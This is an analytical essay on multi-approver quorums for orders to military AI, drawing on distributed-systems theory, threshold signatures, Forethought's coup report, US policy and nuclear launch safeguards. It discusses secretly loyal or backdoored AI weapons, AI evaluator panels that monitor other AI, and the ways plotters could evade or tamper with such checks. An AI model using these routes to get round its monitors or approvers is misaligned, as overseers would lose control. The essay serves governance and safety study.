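# Collusion and paralysis when orders to government AI need several approvers

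## What a command quorum is and the two ways it can fail

A command quorum is a rule under which an order takes effect only when enough members of a fixed group approve it. In an m-of-n quorum, the approval of any m of the group's n members is enough. The number m is the threshold, and the n people (or the offices they hold) are the approvers. Companies use such rules for large payments, and engineers build them into computer networks that must keep working when some machines fail. A quorum is attractive for a powerful government AI system because a few conspirators could not give the system orders by themselves. No government has announced a quorum over military AI, so most of the evidence about how one would work comes from nuclear command, the custody of cryptographic keys, legislatures and air defence.

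Suppose an AI system controls a fleet of armed drones, and five people can approve an order to attack (the president, the defence minister, the chief of the general staff, a senior judge and the chair of a parliamentary committee). If the threshold is one approval, any of the five can start the attack alone, and so can a thief who has copied one of their keys. If the threshold is five, a plotter must win over all of them, which is hard, but the order also fails if the judge is on a plane, the minister has lost a key card, or the committee chair holds out for a concession on the budget. An enemy could also keep the drones grounded at the start of a war by preventing any one of the five from approving the order.

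Thresholds in between trade the difficulty of issuing an order against the difficulty of blocking one. With n approvers and a threshold of m, a group needs m members to issue an order and n − m + 1 to block one, because that many refusals leave only m − 1 people to sign. A group of that size is called a blocking minority. With five approvers and a threshold of three, it takes three people to issue an order and three to block it. With a threshold of four, it takes four to issue and two to block. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so a government can make both issuing and blocking harder only by adding approvers.

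### Safety and liveness

The theory of distributed systems, which studies groups of computers that must act together over unreliable links, would call these two failures violations of safety and liveness. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, found that proving a program with several processes running at once correct required two quite different kinds of proof, one for safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and one for liveness properties, which state that something must happen. In his first example, one process puts messages into a buffer and another takes them out. The safety property is that the first never adds to a full buffer and the second never takes from an empty one. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, described safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as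 what it must eventually do.

A command quorum has safety if it never authorizes an illegitimate order, and liveness if it eventually authorizes a legitimate one. In military use, liveness also requires that the authorization come in time. This sense of safety is narrower than the ordinary one, because a quorum that approves a lawful but disastrous attack still satisfies it.

Alpern and Schneider formally defined the distinction between safety and liveness in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treat a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such runs. If a run violates a safety property, then after some point no continuation can satisfy it. A liveness property can always still be satisfied by some continuation, whatever has happened so far. For example, if the drones accept a forged order, they violate safety, because nothing that happens later can undo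 the acceptance. An order that nobody has approved by noon doesn't yet violate liveness, because it may still be approved at one o'clock.

Under the 1985 definition, a requirement that an order be approved within ten minutes is a safety property, because approval after the deadline cannot undo the failure. In practice, timely approval still belongs with liveness, because absence and refusal threaten both timely and eventual approval, and a lower threshold helps both. The distinction matters when borrowing algorithms from computer science, because a proof of liveness in the strict sense shows only that approval will come eventually, which is little use to an air-defence commander who needs it within minutes.

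Safety and liveness are each easy to achieve alone. A system can avoid accepting bad orders by rejecting every order, or avoid delaying good ones by obeying everyone. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property in their sense is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Any requirement that a single run of a command system either meets or fails can therefore be split into a safety part and a liveness part, and a designer has to consider both.

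### Absent approvers and corrupt ones

The number of approvers a quorum needs depends on how they can fail. The mildest failure is a crash fault, in which an approver stops responding because of death, absence, a lost key or a cut link, but otherwise follows the rules. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) deals with a much worse case. The generals of a Byzantine army surround a city and must agree on a plan by messenger, but some of them are traitors who may do anything, including telling one colleague to attack and another to retreat. A Byzantine fault is therefore one in which the faulty party may behave in any way at all. Lamport and colleagues noted that designers often assume a computer may fail to respond but will never respond incorrectly, and that this assumption is inadequate where reliability has to be extremely high.

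The quorum arithmetic counts Byzantine faults regardless of motive. An official who has taken a bribe is one, and so is an honest official whose key a thief has copied, because the drones cannot tell the thief's signature from the owner's.

Let f be the number of Byzantine approvers, and call an order illegitimate if no honest approver would sign it. (That definition hides a good deal. Lamport and colleagues wanted a guarantee that a few traitors could not push the loyal generals into a bad plan, and they chose not to attempt a formal account of what a bad plan is.) An illegitimate order can collect at most f signatures. It therefore fails whenever

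m ≥ f + 1.

*Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) relies on the same step for databases copied across many servers. A reader accepts an answer only if f + 1 servers give it, so at least one honest server must have given it.

Now suppose that every honest approver is willing to sign a legitimate order and all f corrupt ones refuse. The order collects n − f signatures, and passes whenever

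m ≤ n − f.

With n approvers, f of whom may be corrupt, a threshold can meet both conditions only if f + 1 ≤ n − f, or equivalently n ≥ 2f + 1. Three approvers can withstand one corrupt member with a threshold of two, and five can withstand two with a threshold of three. At these minimum sizes, a bare majority is the only threshold that works.

Honest approvers do not always agree. Anyone who dissents counts as a refusal, so in a quorum of exactly 2f + 1 members, a single honest dissenter can block an order if all f corrupt members also refuse. The drones then continue what they were doing, which is much less reassuring when the blocked order was to call off an attack already under way than when it was to launch one.

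### Two contradictory orders

A three-of-five quorum stops two conspirators from forging an order, but one corrupt approver can still get two contradictory orders through. Suppose two honest approvers have read a report that justifies an attack, and they sign an order to attack. Two other honest approvers have seen a later report and sign an order to hold. If the fifth approver is corrupt and signs both, each order has three valid signatures.

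Two conflicting valid orders may do no harm if the AI system runs in one place, because the system can number its decisions and accept only the first valid order for each number. If it runs at several bases that cannot always reach one another, half the fleet may attack while the other half holds, each with genuine authorization.

The remedy is to make any two quorums overlap in at least one honest person. Two orders that each carry m signatures have 2m signatures between them. With only n approvers to provide them, at least 2m − n people must have signed both. An honest approver signs at most one of two contradictory orders, so if the overlap is larger than the number of corrupt approvers, the two orders cannot both pass:

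2m − n ≥ f + 1.

The order must still be able to pass when all f corrupt approvers refuse, so m can be at most n − f. Substituting m = n − f into the inequality gives 2(n − f) − n ≥ f + 1, so n ≥ 3f + 1. Malkhi and Reiter reach the same bound for servers that hold digitally signed data, using quorums of (n + f + 1)/2 members, rounded up.

With seven approvers and two of them corrupt, that formula gives a threshold of five. The table shows how many corrupt approvers it takes to cause each kind of failure when n is seven. A zero means honest disagreement is enough to cause the failure.

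| Threshold | Forge an order | Block an order | Pass two contradictory orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 7 |

A threshold can withstand two corrupt approvers only if every number in its row is at least three, and five is the only threshold that qualifies. A simple majority, the usual choice for a committee, has a number below three in the last column.

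In a five-of-seven quorum, if the two corrupt members refuse to sign, all five honest ones must, so one honest member with a dead phone blocks the order. To allow for c crash faults on top of the f Byzantine ones, the threshold m must satisfy m ≤ n − f − c. The overlap condition does not change, because an absent approver cannot sign two contradictory orders. Together the two conditions give n ≥ 3f + 2c + 1. Tolerating two corrupt approvers and one absentee therefore requires nine approvers and a threshold of six. Each additional corrupt approver requires three more seats, and each additional absentee requires two. Where contradictory orders are not a concern, the bound is only n ≥ 2f + c + 1, and these requirements fall to two seats and one.

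Lamport and colleagues had reached 3f + 1 by another route. Their proof starts with a commander and two lieutenants, where one of the three is a traitor. The first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the second lieutenant tells him the commander said "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which. He must obey a loyal commander, so he has to attack in both cases. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must obey the order he heard directly, so a treacherous commander can make one lieutenant attack and the other retreat. The proof extends to larger armies by letting each of the three generals stand in for up to a third of the total.

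Unforgeable signatures remove this difficulty. The lieutenants show each other the orders they received, and if the commander signed two different ones, his signatures expose him. With signed messages, the generals can reach agreement despite any number of traitors. A ministry of defence can sign its messages, but it avoids the 3f + 1 requirement only if recipients can also detect that a message has not arrived. They need time-outs to do this, which require a known limit on how long messages take and clocks that roughly agree.

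That limit is doubtful in a war. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) presents a system for networks like the internet, where delays have no known bound. The system needs 3f + 1 machines to tolerate f faulty ones, even though its messages are signed. The same argument applies to seven approvers, two of them corrupt. No one can safely wait for more than five answers, since two may never come. But the two silent approvers may be honest people on a bad line, and then the five answers include three honest ones and two corrupt ones. With six approvers, only four answers can be counted on, and the same reasoning leaves two honest answers and two corrupt ones, so the honest approvers no longer have a majority.

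Castro and Liskov also warned against any design whose safety rests on time-outs. An attacker can slow down honest members until the rest take them for faulty and exclude them, which is generally easier than taking control of one. Their own algorithm stays safe however slow the network is, and gives up only liveness if delays keep growing. A command quorum with the same priorities would never issue contradictory orders under jamming, though it might issue none. (Whether the others can ever be sure that a silent approver is dead and not merely slow is a separate problem, and a hard one.)

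The overlap rule prevents contradiction, but it does not make honest approvers agree. If the threshold is five and the five honest members split three to two while the corrupt pair abstains, nothing is approved. Computer algorithms deal with this by adding rounds of messages and a rotating leader who proposes what to vote on. Those rounds take time, and Lamport and colleagues cite a proof that any solution to their problem that tolerates f traitors must allow for chains of f + 1 messages, sent one after another.

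### Making the count binding

The calculations above assume that the drones will ignore an order with too few approvals, which cryptography can ensure. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when six or more of them are present. With ordinary padlocks they need 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. Shamir instead turns the key into a number and hides the number in a curve. For a threshold of three, the curve is a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the height of the secret, and each approver gets one point on it. Three points determine a parabola, so any three approvers can recover the secret. With only two points, the parabola could still cross the axis at any height, so two approvers learn nothing about the secret. For a threshold of m, the curve is a random polynomial of degree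 m − 1, and the arithmetic is done modulo a prime so that every candidate secret stays equally likely.

Shamir described the same trade-off in signing company cheques. Giving every executive the signing key is convenient but easy to misuse, while requiring all of them to cooperate is safe but inconvenient. He proposed splitting the key into n = 2m − 1 shares, any m of which can recover it. The owners can then lose m − 1 shares and still recover the key, while a thief who obtains m − 1 of the remaining m cannot. This follows the 2f + 1 rule and adds that the lost shares and the stolen ones need not be the same.

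In Shamir's scheme for signing cheques, a device briefly rebuilds the whole key, signs, and destroys the key. Whoever controls the device at that moment can keep the key and sign every later order alone. Threshold signatures prevent this because nobody ever assembles the secret key. Each approver uses a share of the key to compute a partial signature on a particular order, any m partial signatures combine into a complete one, and the drones check it against a single public key. In some schemes the complete signature does not show who took part, so a government that wants to hold signers accountable may prefer to collect m ordinary signatures.

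The creation of the key shares is another weak point. *REACTIVE*, by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, examines how election trustees jointly generate the key that protects the secrecy of votes. In one published method, where three trustees must all cooperate to decrypt, two dishonest trustees can enable one of them to learn the entire key while all the honest trustee's checks still pass. Requiring each participant to prove knowledge of his own secret fixes this with little extra work. But a government that used a flawed procedure could believe for years that it had a three-of-three quorum when one person held the whole key. Even secure key generation does not protect the hardware that checks the signatures, so someone who can load a new public key into the drones can command them without the approvers.

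### Officials are not servers

The counting rules apply to people as well as machines only if f means the same thing for both, and it is harder to keep f small with people. Castro and Liskov assume that machines fail independently, and they say that under malicious attack this requires each machine to have different software, a different operating system, a different password and a different administrator. Few cabinets would meet an equivalent standard, because ministers share a party, a building and usually a patron.

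The approvers can also all be persuaded at once without any of them being corrupt. Lamport and colleagues noted that their algorithms make every processor use the same input but cannot make a faulty input correct, which is why they wanted a missile defence system to have redundant radars as well as redundant computers. Seven officials who read the same false briefing may all sign in good faith. If the AI system that will carry out the order also wrote the briefing, the quorum provides little independent check on that system.

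Approvers may not exercise any judgment. Benaloh and colleagues write that election trustees rarely understand their responsibilities clearly, typically all run identical software, and often just press the buttons they are told to press. This is an expert judgment about elections, where a trustee has little reason to suspect anything. A minister who must approve an attack would presumably examine the request more carefully, but also have less time and a superior waiting for the answer.

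The formulas assume that the approvers stay the same, so they don't account for replacement. A president who can dismiss approvers and appoint successors the same afternoon needs only m seats he can fill, rather than m current approvers who agree with him, so even a five-of-seven threshold may not stop him. In that case, fixed terms or appointment by different bodies would improve safety more than adding two approvers.

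Finally, one bomb can kill several approvers, and one blackmailer with access to a ministry's files may control several. Malkhi and Reiter account for such shared causes by listing the groups of servers that might fail together, such as those that stand near each other or run the same software. For signed data, they require that no three of the listed groups together include every server. Nine approvers are enough to tolerate any two traitors, since 3f + 1 is seven when f is two. But if the nine sit in three departments of three, and any one department might be corrupted as a whole, three groups cover all nine and no threshold works. Adding a fourth department makes the problem solvable by counting each department as one approver and requiring three of the four to consent to an order.

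## Proposals to require several approvers for orders to military AI

The main reason to want a quorum over military AI is that it could replace a check that human soldiers provide today. A general who wants to overthrow a government needs people to drive the tanks, hold the airport and arrest the ministers, and those people may refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, warns that weapons loyal to one leader would make their cooperation unnecessary. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.)

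Forethought argues that mature democracies rarely see military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. That expectation probably explains much of this, since a captain who thinks the rest of the army would resist a coup has good reason not to join one, whatever he thinks of the government. Machines built to obey one person would have neither that loyalty nor any doubts about whether others would join. A coup would not require an army made up entirely of such machines, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

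A quorum is meant to guard against what Forethought calls a "flawed command structure", in which a military deploys autonomous weapons that give too much weight to one person's orders. The leader doesn't need to hack or hide anything, because the weapons do what their designers intended. Forethought gives several reasons why a careful military might still build such weapons. The head of state is often the formal head of the armed forces, and so has a reasonable case for demanding the weapons' obedience. Designers may also train a system to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which prevails when they conflict. In a war or a crisis, officials may rush weapons into service and leave that question for later.

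One option is to build weapons that refuse illegal orders. Forethought favours this, but concedes that people may not trust an AI system to make difficult legal judgments, and that a leader with AI advisers could write a justification clever enough to persuade it. A quorum requires less of the AI system, which only has to count valid approvals while people judge the order. A clever justification might still work, but it would have to persuade several people.

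A quorum would do little against the other routes to a coup that Forethought describes. Weapons secretly loyal to their developer could act without the required approvals, a hacker could bypass the requirement, and a private drone army built in secret would not be subject to it. All of these dangers depend on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when the report came out.

### Splitting command or sharing it

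Forethought offers two ways to keep one person from controlling too many autonomous weapons. Under split command, lower-ranking officers each control a small group of weapons, and a general can use a large force only through them. Under joint approval, the only one of the two that is strictly a quorum, a large group of weapons acts as a coordinated force, but several people must approve its orders. Larger changes in strategic objectives could need more approvers, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

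Dividing command among officers fails differently from requiring a quorum. Suppose a hundred officers each command one per cent of a drone fleet. Any of them can misuse that one per cent alone, and if one is unreachable, one per cent of the fleet sits idle. If orders to the whole fleet instead need approval from five of seven officials, three corrupt officials can ground every drone by refusing approval, and five can direct them all.

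Split command offers less protection against coups than it first appears to. If a tenth of the fleet is enough to seize the capital, a plotter needs only ten willing officers out of a hundred. He can seek out the most sympathetic ones or, if he controls promotions, promote sympathizers. Split command also depends on the drones rejecting any order that bypasses the officer in charge, since otherwise a head of state could command them directly. But unlike a high approval threshold, it keeps working when a few officers die or lose contact.

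Forethought describes its rules as preliminary, and the proposal does not specify a threshold, number of approvers or time limit. This is understandable in a report about coups in general, but a defence ministry would have to set all three before building the system.

Another problem with the sliding scale is that someone has to decide how large a change each order makes. A plotter would try to break one large order into several small ones. He might move the drones to a base near the capital for an exercise, then revise the list of protected buildings, then shorten the delay before the drones may fire. If each step needs only two approvals, he never needs the full quorum. The official or software that classifies orders therefore has nearly as much power as the approvers. A rule based on the result would be harder to evade. For instance, it could require the full quorum whenever more than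 a fixed number of armed drones came within range of the capital.

The court's role needs a time limit as well. If an order needed the court's approval, it would be blocked whenever the judges could not be reached. If the court instead had a veto, silence would count as consent, so the order could go ahead without them. But it would have to wait long enough for the judges to object. Ten minutes would barely give them time to read it, and ten days would make the drones useless in most wars. The waiting period might have to vary with the order, which brings back the problem of classifying orders.

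A leader could also try to abolish the quorum before staging a coup. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader might remove many of its safeguards, but argues that many people who seize power are opportunists who act only when the means are available. A quorum that would take a president six months and a public fight to dismantle could still deter an impulsive coup, though it would do less to prevent one planned for years.

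The quorum must cover changes to the drones as well as orders to them. Forethought suggests that AI companies require permission from several parties before anyone can use a model without safeguards, and have several people review all the code that goes into developing a model. The same controls would matter for a drone fleet, since an engineer who could retrain the drones without anyone else's approval could train them to carry out orders that lack the required approvals.

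### Where US policy is heading

US policy relies on a single line of command. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster. It attributes public trust in the military to an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out the mission. It defines the chain of command as a properly designated succession of individuals who exercise authority, direction and control to accomplish a lawful objective.

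When command passes through a succession of individuals, each can give an order alone. The definition doesn't prohibit a president from requiring a second signature. The word "lawful" would presumably exclude an order to stage a coup, but the memorandum assigns nobody to check that an order is lawful before an autonomous weapon acts on it.

The White House and Forethought disagree most directly about whether the companies that supply the AI should be able to block its use. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which the military depends, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Forethought wants contracts to let companies veto particularly dangerous projects or deployments. The NSPM-11 requirement follows a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which Nguyen and Horowitz describe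 in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Anthropic refused to drop contractual limits on the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

A company that can refuse a deployment is one of the few checks on a leader that the leader does not appoint. But if an unelected company can switch off drones in the middle of a war, it can block military orders by itself, and a foreign intelligence service that broke into its network might gain the same power. A veto over deployment, used openly and before a war, seems much easier to justify than a switch the company can use at any time.

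The two sides agree on using several suppliers. NSPM-11 directs agencies to obtain AI models from several vendors because the administration does not want to depend on one. Forethought recommends several providers so that no single developer can subvert the whole force.

NSPM-11 also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, within 90 days. The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the version to be updated dates from January 2023. That version requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that still lacks a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The phrase concerns the quality of human judgment and doesn't specify how many people must exercise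 it.

The deadline for the update was 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, or what the new text contains. NSPM-11 calls for an update that will ensure AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", so a requirement for several approvers would be a surprise. The memorandum also orders annual reviews. *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another US think tank, notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Each review would be a chance for supporters of a quorum to propose one, or for an administration that disliked the rule to drop it.

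The definition of "autonomous weapon" is in dispute. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions, while CSIS discusses treating a whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The choice would matter for a quorum rule, because if the rule covered only orders to drones, someone who controlled the software that chose their targets could redirect an attack without issuing an order.

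Congress has focused on other dangers. In a letter of 12 June, the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians. Gallego also worried that an adversary might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into causing an incident that made the United States lose its bases in an allied country. None of his six questions was about a commander misusing weapons that worked properly.

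The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June, goes further on human control. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, termination and manual control, and to keep records of how they selected targets. It would also prohibit using autonomy or AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. A single officer at a console could satisfy the supervision rules. The records might help investigators identify an officer who abused that position, but only if the investigators had not been dismissed.

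The Pentagon's targeting doctrine may leave even less room for a quorum. The Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 without announcing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV. The doctrine contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems.

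If the AI system initiates an action, there is no order for five people to approve. The attack goes ahead unless someone stops it, so liveness is not a concern, and safety depends on how quickly the monitors react. The important threshold is then the number of people needed to halt an attack. A quorum could still approve the standing instructions under which the system chose its targets, but it could not approve each strike. The passage describes a possible future, however. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

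Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans on 30 September 2026 for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a new Pentagon headquarters for drones and robots. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon intends to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027.

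The plans for a single four-star headquarters for autonomous weapons are so far mostly about building and buying the machines, although such a headquarters sounds like the concentration of power that Forethought fears. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes an October letter in which the project's leaders wrote that combatant commanders, the officers who run operations in regions such as the Pacific, must be able to use the systems in combat, and that each region should build its own mix. This would roughly split command, but among far fewer officers than in Forethought's version, all of whom answer to the same secretary and president.

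Sources disagree about whether creating the command requires authorization by statute. Vincent writes that it does. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* holds that the president can establish it under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, although the commander would need Senate confirmation and special budget powers might need legislation. If the executive can set up the command alone, it can probably also change who controls the weapons, and any quorum inside the command would last only as long as the president wanted it. The Senate committee's draft would authorize a similar command by statute, which could give Congress a way to attach conditions.

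### The case for a single line of command

The doctrine's argument from speed is serious. A quorum can move only as fast as the slowest approver it needs, and an enemy with no such rule will have fired by then. But the harm from waiting varies greatly between orders. An officer shooting down an incoming drone has no time to collect five signatures, whereas a government that wants to move its fleet from a foreign front to its own capital usually does. Forethought's sliding scale fits this difference, since one officer could direct fire within limits a larger group had approved beforehand. The hard cases come in the first hours of a war, when the largest decisions are also urgent.

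A single line of command also makes it clear whom to blame, whereas if five officials sign an order, each can claim to have relied on the other four. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, writes that experts from both parties have long argued for keeping humans responsible and accountable for military AI, and he sees NSPM-11 as largely continuous with the Biden memorandum it replaced. But he cautions that such a framework works only if the people who enforce it respect institutional checks and balances, and he doubts that others will trust this White House to do so.

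His reservation applies especially to coups. Courts, legislatures and elections hold commanders accountable after the fact. This can deter a commander from negligence or a war crime because he expects those institutions to still be there afterward. A successful coup removes them or takes control of them. A quorum acts before the order takes effect, so it doesn't depend on the courts surviving the attempt.

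The objection that these proposals weaken elected control is harder to answer. If five of seven officials must approve an order, three can block an elected president by withholding their signatures. If those three are generals, a rule meant to prevent a military coup gives the military a veto over civilian government. The three could also demand concessions, such as refusing to approve the defense of a border province until the president replaced a minister they disliked. Giving seats to legislators would reduce this problem, since voters chose them too, but it would bring party politics into the approval of military orders.

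Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, points out that NSPM-11 does not settle whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what a military AI system may lawfully do. He wants Congress to write the limits into law. A statute would restrain a president who respected it and give honest approvers a reason to refuse one who did not, but it would not by itself make the drones reject his orders.

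These arguments favour requiring a quorum for a narrow set of orders rather than for all of them. The case for a single line of command is strongest for ordinary operations abroad, where speed matters and the courts will still be functioning afterwards, and weakest for orders to use force at home, which are rarer and can more often wait. Forethought considers a stricter rule for domestic orders, under which fully autonomous weapons could never fire on the country's own citizens and human soldiers would deal with any insurrection. The government would then not have to choose approvers for these orders, but the weapons would have to distinguish citizens from foreign invaders, and Forethought warns of dangerous edge cases.

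### AI models as approvers

The approvers in these proposals are people. A designer could instead have several AI models review another AI system's proposed action, which would proceed only if enough of them approved. Forethought makes a similar suggestion, that systems from several AI projects could monitor each other in high-stakes settings to limit the harm from one project's secretly loyal models, but it does not propose a vote or a threshold.

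AI evaluators would always be available and would answer in seconds, so unlike a committee of ministers, they might keep up with a system that initiated its own attacks. They could check whether a strike fell within the standing orders, whether the target was on a protected list, and whether enough officials had signed. But they would not restore the check that comes from a leader needing the cooperation of soldiers, who have their own reasons to refuse. If the leader controlled how the evaluators were trained, adding more of them would not constrain him further.

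Evaluators may also share faults. If a panel has five models and a threshold of three, a developer that supplies three of the models can approve anything. Buying from five companies may not be enough, because Forethought expects AI systems to help build their successors, and a secret loyalty could pass from one generation to the next. It also warns that separate weapons makers provide little independence if they all use one project's AI to design their products. If we group models that might share a hidden fault, as Malkhi and Reiter grouped servers, a panel of twenty might contain only two or three independent approvers.

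A government could use both kinds of panel. A quorum of officials would approve the standing orders, and the evaluators would check each action against those orders and refer doubtful ones back to a human. The officials would see only the cases that the evaluators referred, so a plotter would do better to tamper with the evaluators than to bribe the officials. Any change to the evaluators would therefore need the officials' approval as well.

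## Locks, paired officers and launch votes in the US nuclear force

The US nuclear force has long required more than one person to launch a missile, which makes it the closest military precedent for a quorum over AI weapons. Feaver (2017), a political scientist, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that an "always/never dilemma" is central to nuclear command. The weapons must always work when a legitimate authority orders their use, and never otherwise. Scott Sagan, another political scientist, wrote that these demands require the military "to do the impossible" (quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*).

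"Never" is a safety requirement, though it also covers accidents that no approval rule can prevent, such as a fire that sets off a bomb. "Always" is a liveness requirement under very harsh conditions. The politicians Sagan describes wanted forces that could strike at any time and under every conceivable circumstance, including just after a surprise attack has killed most of the people who would pass on the order.

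The president can order a launch alone, so the approvals in this system come from officers lower in the chain of command. They check that an order is genuine and do not judge whether it is wise.

### Two officers, a lock and a sealed code

The two-person rule requires two qualified people to watch each other whenever either comes near a nuclear weapon or its controls. In the underground launch centres for Minuteman missiles, the land-based missiles that the United States keeps in silos, two officers must turn their launch keys together. The National Park Service says the switches at one centre are 12 feet apart, too far for one person to turn both. Because this is a two-of-two quorum, a rogue officer cannot launch alone, but an officer who panics, falls ill or refuses prevents the whole centre from launching. According to Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, the Air Force's reliability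 programme screens out both people who might launch without orders and people who might not turn their keys when ordered to.

Pairing helps only if the two officers check each other. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later a critic of US nuclear policy, said that crews of his era slept on duty in violation of the rule. The Air Force later allowed one officer at a time to nap, provided the launch centre's blast door stayed shut. In 2013 crews at two bases left the door open anyway, as Air & Space Forces Magazine noted. The following year investigators found 34 officers cheating on their monthly certification exams, and the Air Force eventually decertified 92 missileers, according to NTI's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes*. Officers who cover for each other on an exam may also do so when one breaks a safety rule, which would make the second officer's approval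 a weaker safeguard.

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents a warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. It protects against thieves and rogue guards. Blair, Philippe and Weiner (2020) explain in *Right of Launch* that technicians release these locks on silo and submarine missiles before fitting the warheads. A missile in its silo instead needs a separate unlock code, which arrives with the launch order. (Blair and others have used "permissive action link" for both.) Without the unlock code, the crew's keys cannot launch the missile, so even a united crew cannot launch on its own initiative. But an enemy who cuts communications before the code arrives can disable missiles without hitting them.

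Sealed authenticators guard against forged orders. Each crew keeps secret codes in a safe and compares them with the code in any order it receives. The president carries a different code, on a laminated card, which only proves his identity to the duty officer at the Pentagon. Blair (2020) points out in *Loose cannons* that the military has always held the codes that authenticate a launch order. A crew could not distinguish a presidential order from one sent by an officer with access to those codes. It would also have to reject a genuine order that arrived garbled.

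A valid code also doesn't show that anyone meant to send the order. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command, the headquarters for US nuclear forces, mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

### The all-zero code

Blair (2004) claimed in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* that the locks on Minuteman missiles were of little use until 1977 because everyone knew the combination. Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, had ordered the locks. According to Blair, Strategic Air Command, which then ran the missile force, installed them but set them all to 00000000, because it worried less about a rogue crew than about a code that might delay a wartime launch. The launch checklist even told crews to make sure that nobody had dialled in any other digit. When Blair told McNamara this, McNamara said he was "shocked, absolutely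 shocked and outraged".

When the House Armed Services Committee asked about the story, the Air Force denied it, saying that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile (Nextgov, *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'*, 2014). Enabling a missile unlocks it so that it will respond to a launch command.

Blair (2015) answered by citing Air Force manuals. In the 1973 manual, the code switches are set to 00000000 "under normal conditions". That doesn't settle what crews would have dialled in a war, but the launch checklist in the same manual includes turning the enable switch and has no step for entering a code. The March 1978 checklist includes that step. Blair also quotes Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which describes a plan for "removing the launch enable code" from the launch centres and sending it with the launch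 order instead.

The official history is the strongest evidence because it does not depend on anyone's memory. If the code was inside the launch centre until 1977, a crew could unlock its missiles without help from higher command, whatever the digits were. Blair therefore has the better case on the committee's question, which was whether the safeguard had worked. The Air Force's denial may still be literally true, since no crew has ever enabled a missile to fight a war.

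For fifteen years, the secretary's order had not been enough to make the lock effective. In Blair's later account, that changed in 1977 because Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. The remaining crews would be on duty more often, so the command decided to let one officer sleep, and it needed a working lock because a sleeping officer could not watch the other. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missle* records a move to single 24-hour shifts in July of that year.

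A military command that operated AI weapons would have the same motive to weaken its quorum. It might keep copies of all seven approvers' keys for emergencies while civilian leaders still believed that an attack needed five approvers. An inspector who checked only whether the missiles had locks would have passed Minuteman in 1970. To find the fault, he would have had to ask a crew whether it could unlock a missile without outside help.

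### How the missiles count votes

A squadron has five launch centres, each with a crew of two. Each centre is responsible for ten missiles but can send commands to all 50 in the squadron. A crew casts one launch vote by turning its keys, and Wiese writes that a launch requires votes from two crews. The second vote can also come from an airborne command post.

Leaving the aircraft aside, this is a two-of-five quorum in which each member is itself a two-of-two quorum. Four people can launch if they make up two complete crews. Four people can also block a launch by refusing, if they sit in four different centres, because only one crew is then left to vote. Of the 210 possible groups of four among the ten officers on duty, 80 have one member in each of four centres and only 10 consist of two complete crews. A plotter who recruited four officers at random would therefore have about a 38 per cent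 chance of being able to block a launch and a 5 per cent chance of being able to carry one out. Under a plain four-of-ten rule, any four officers could launch and it would take seven to block.

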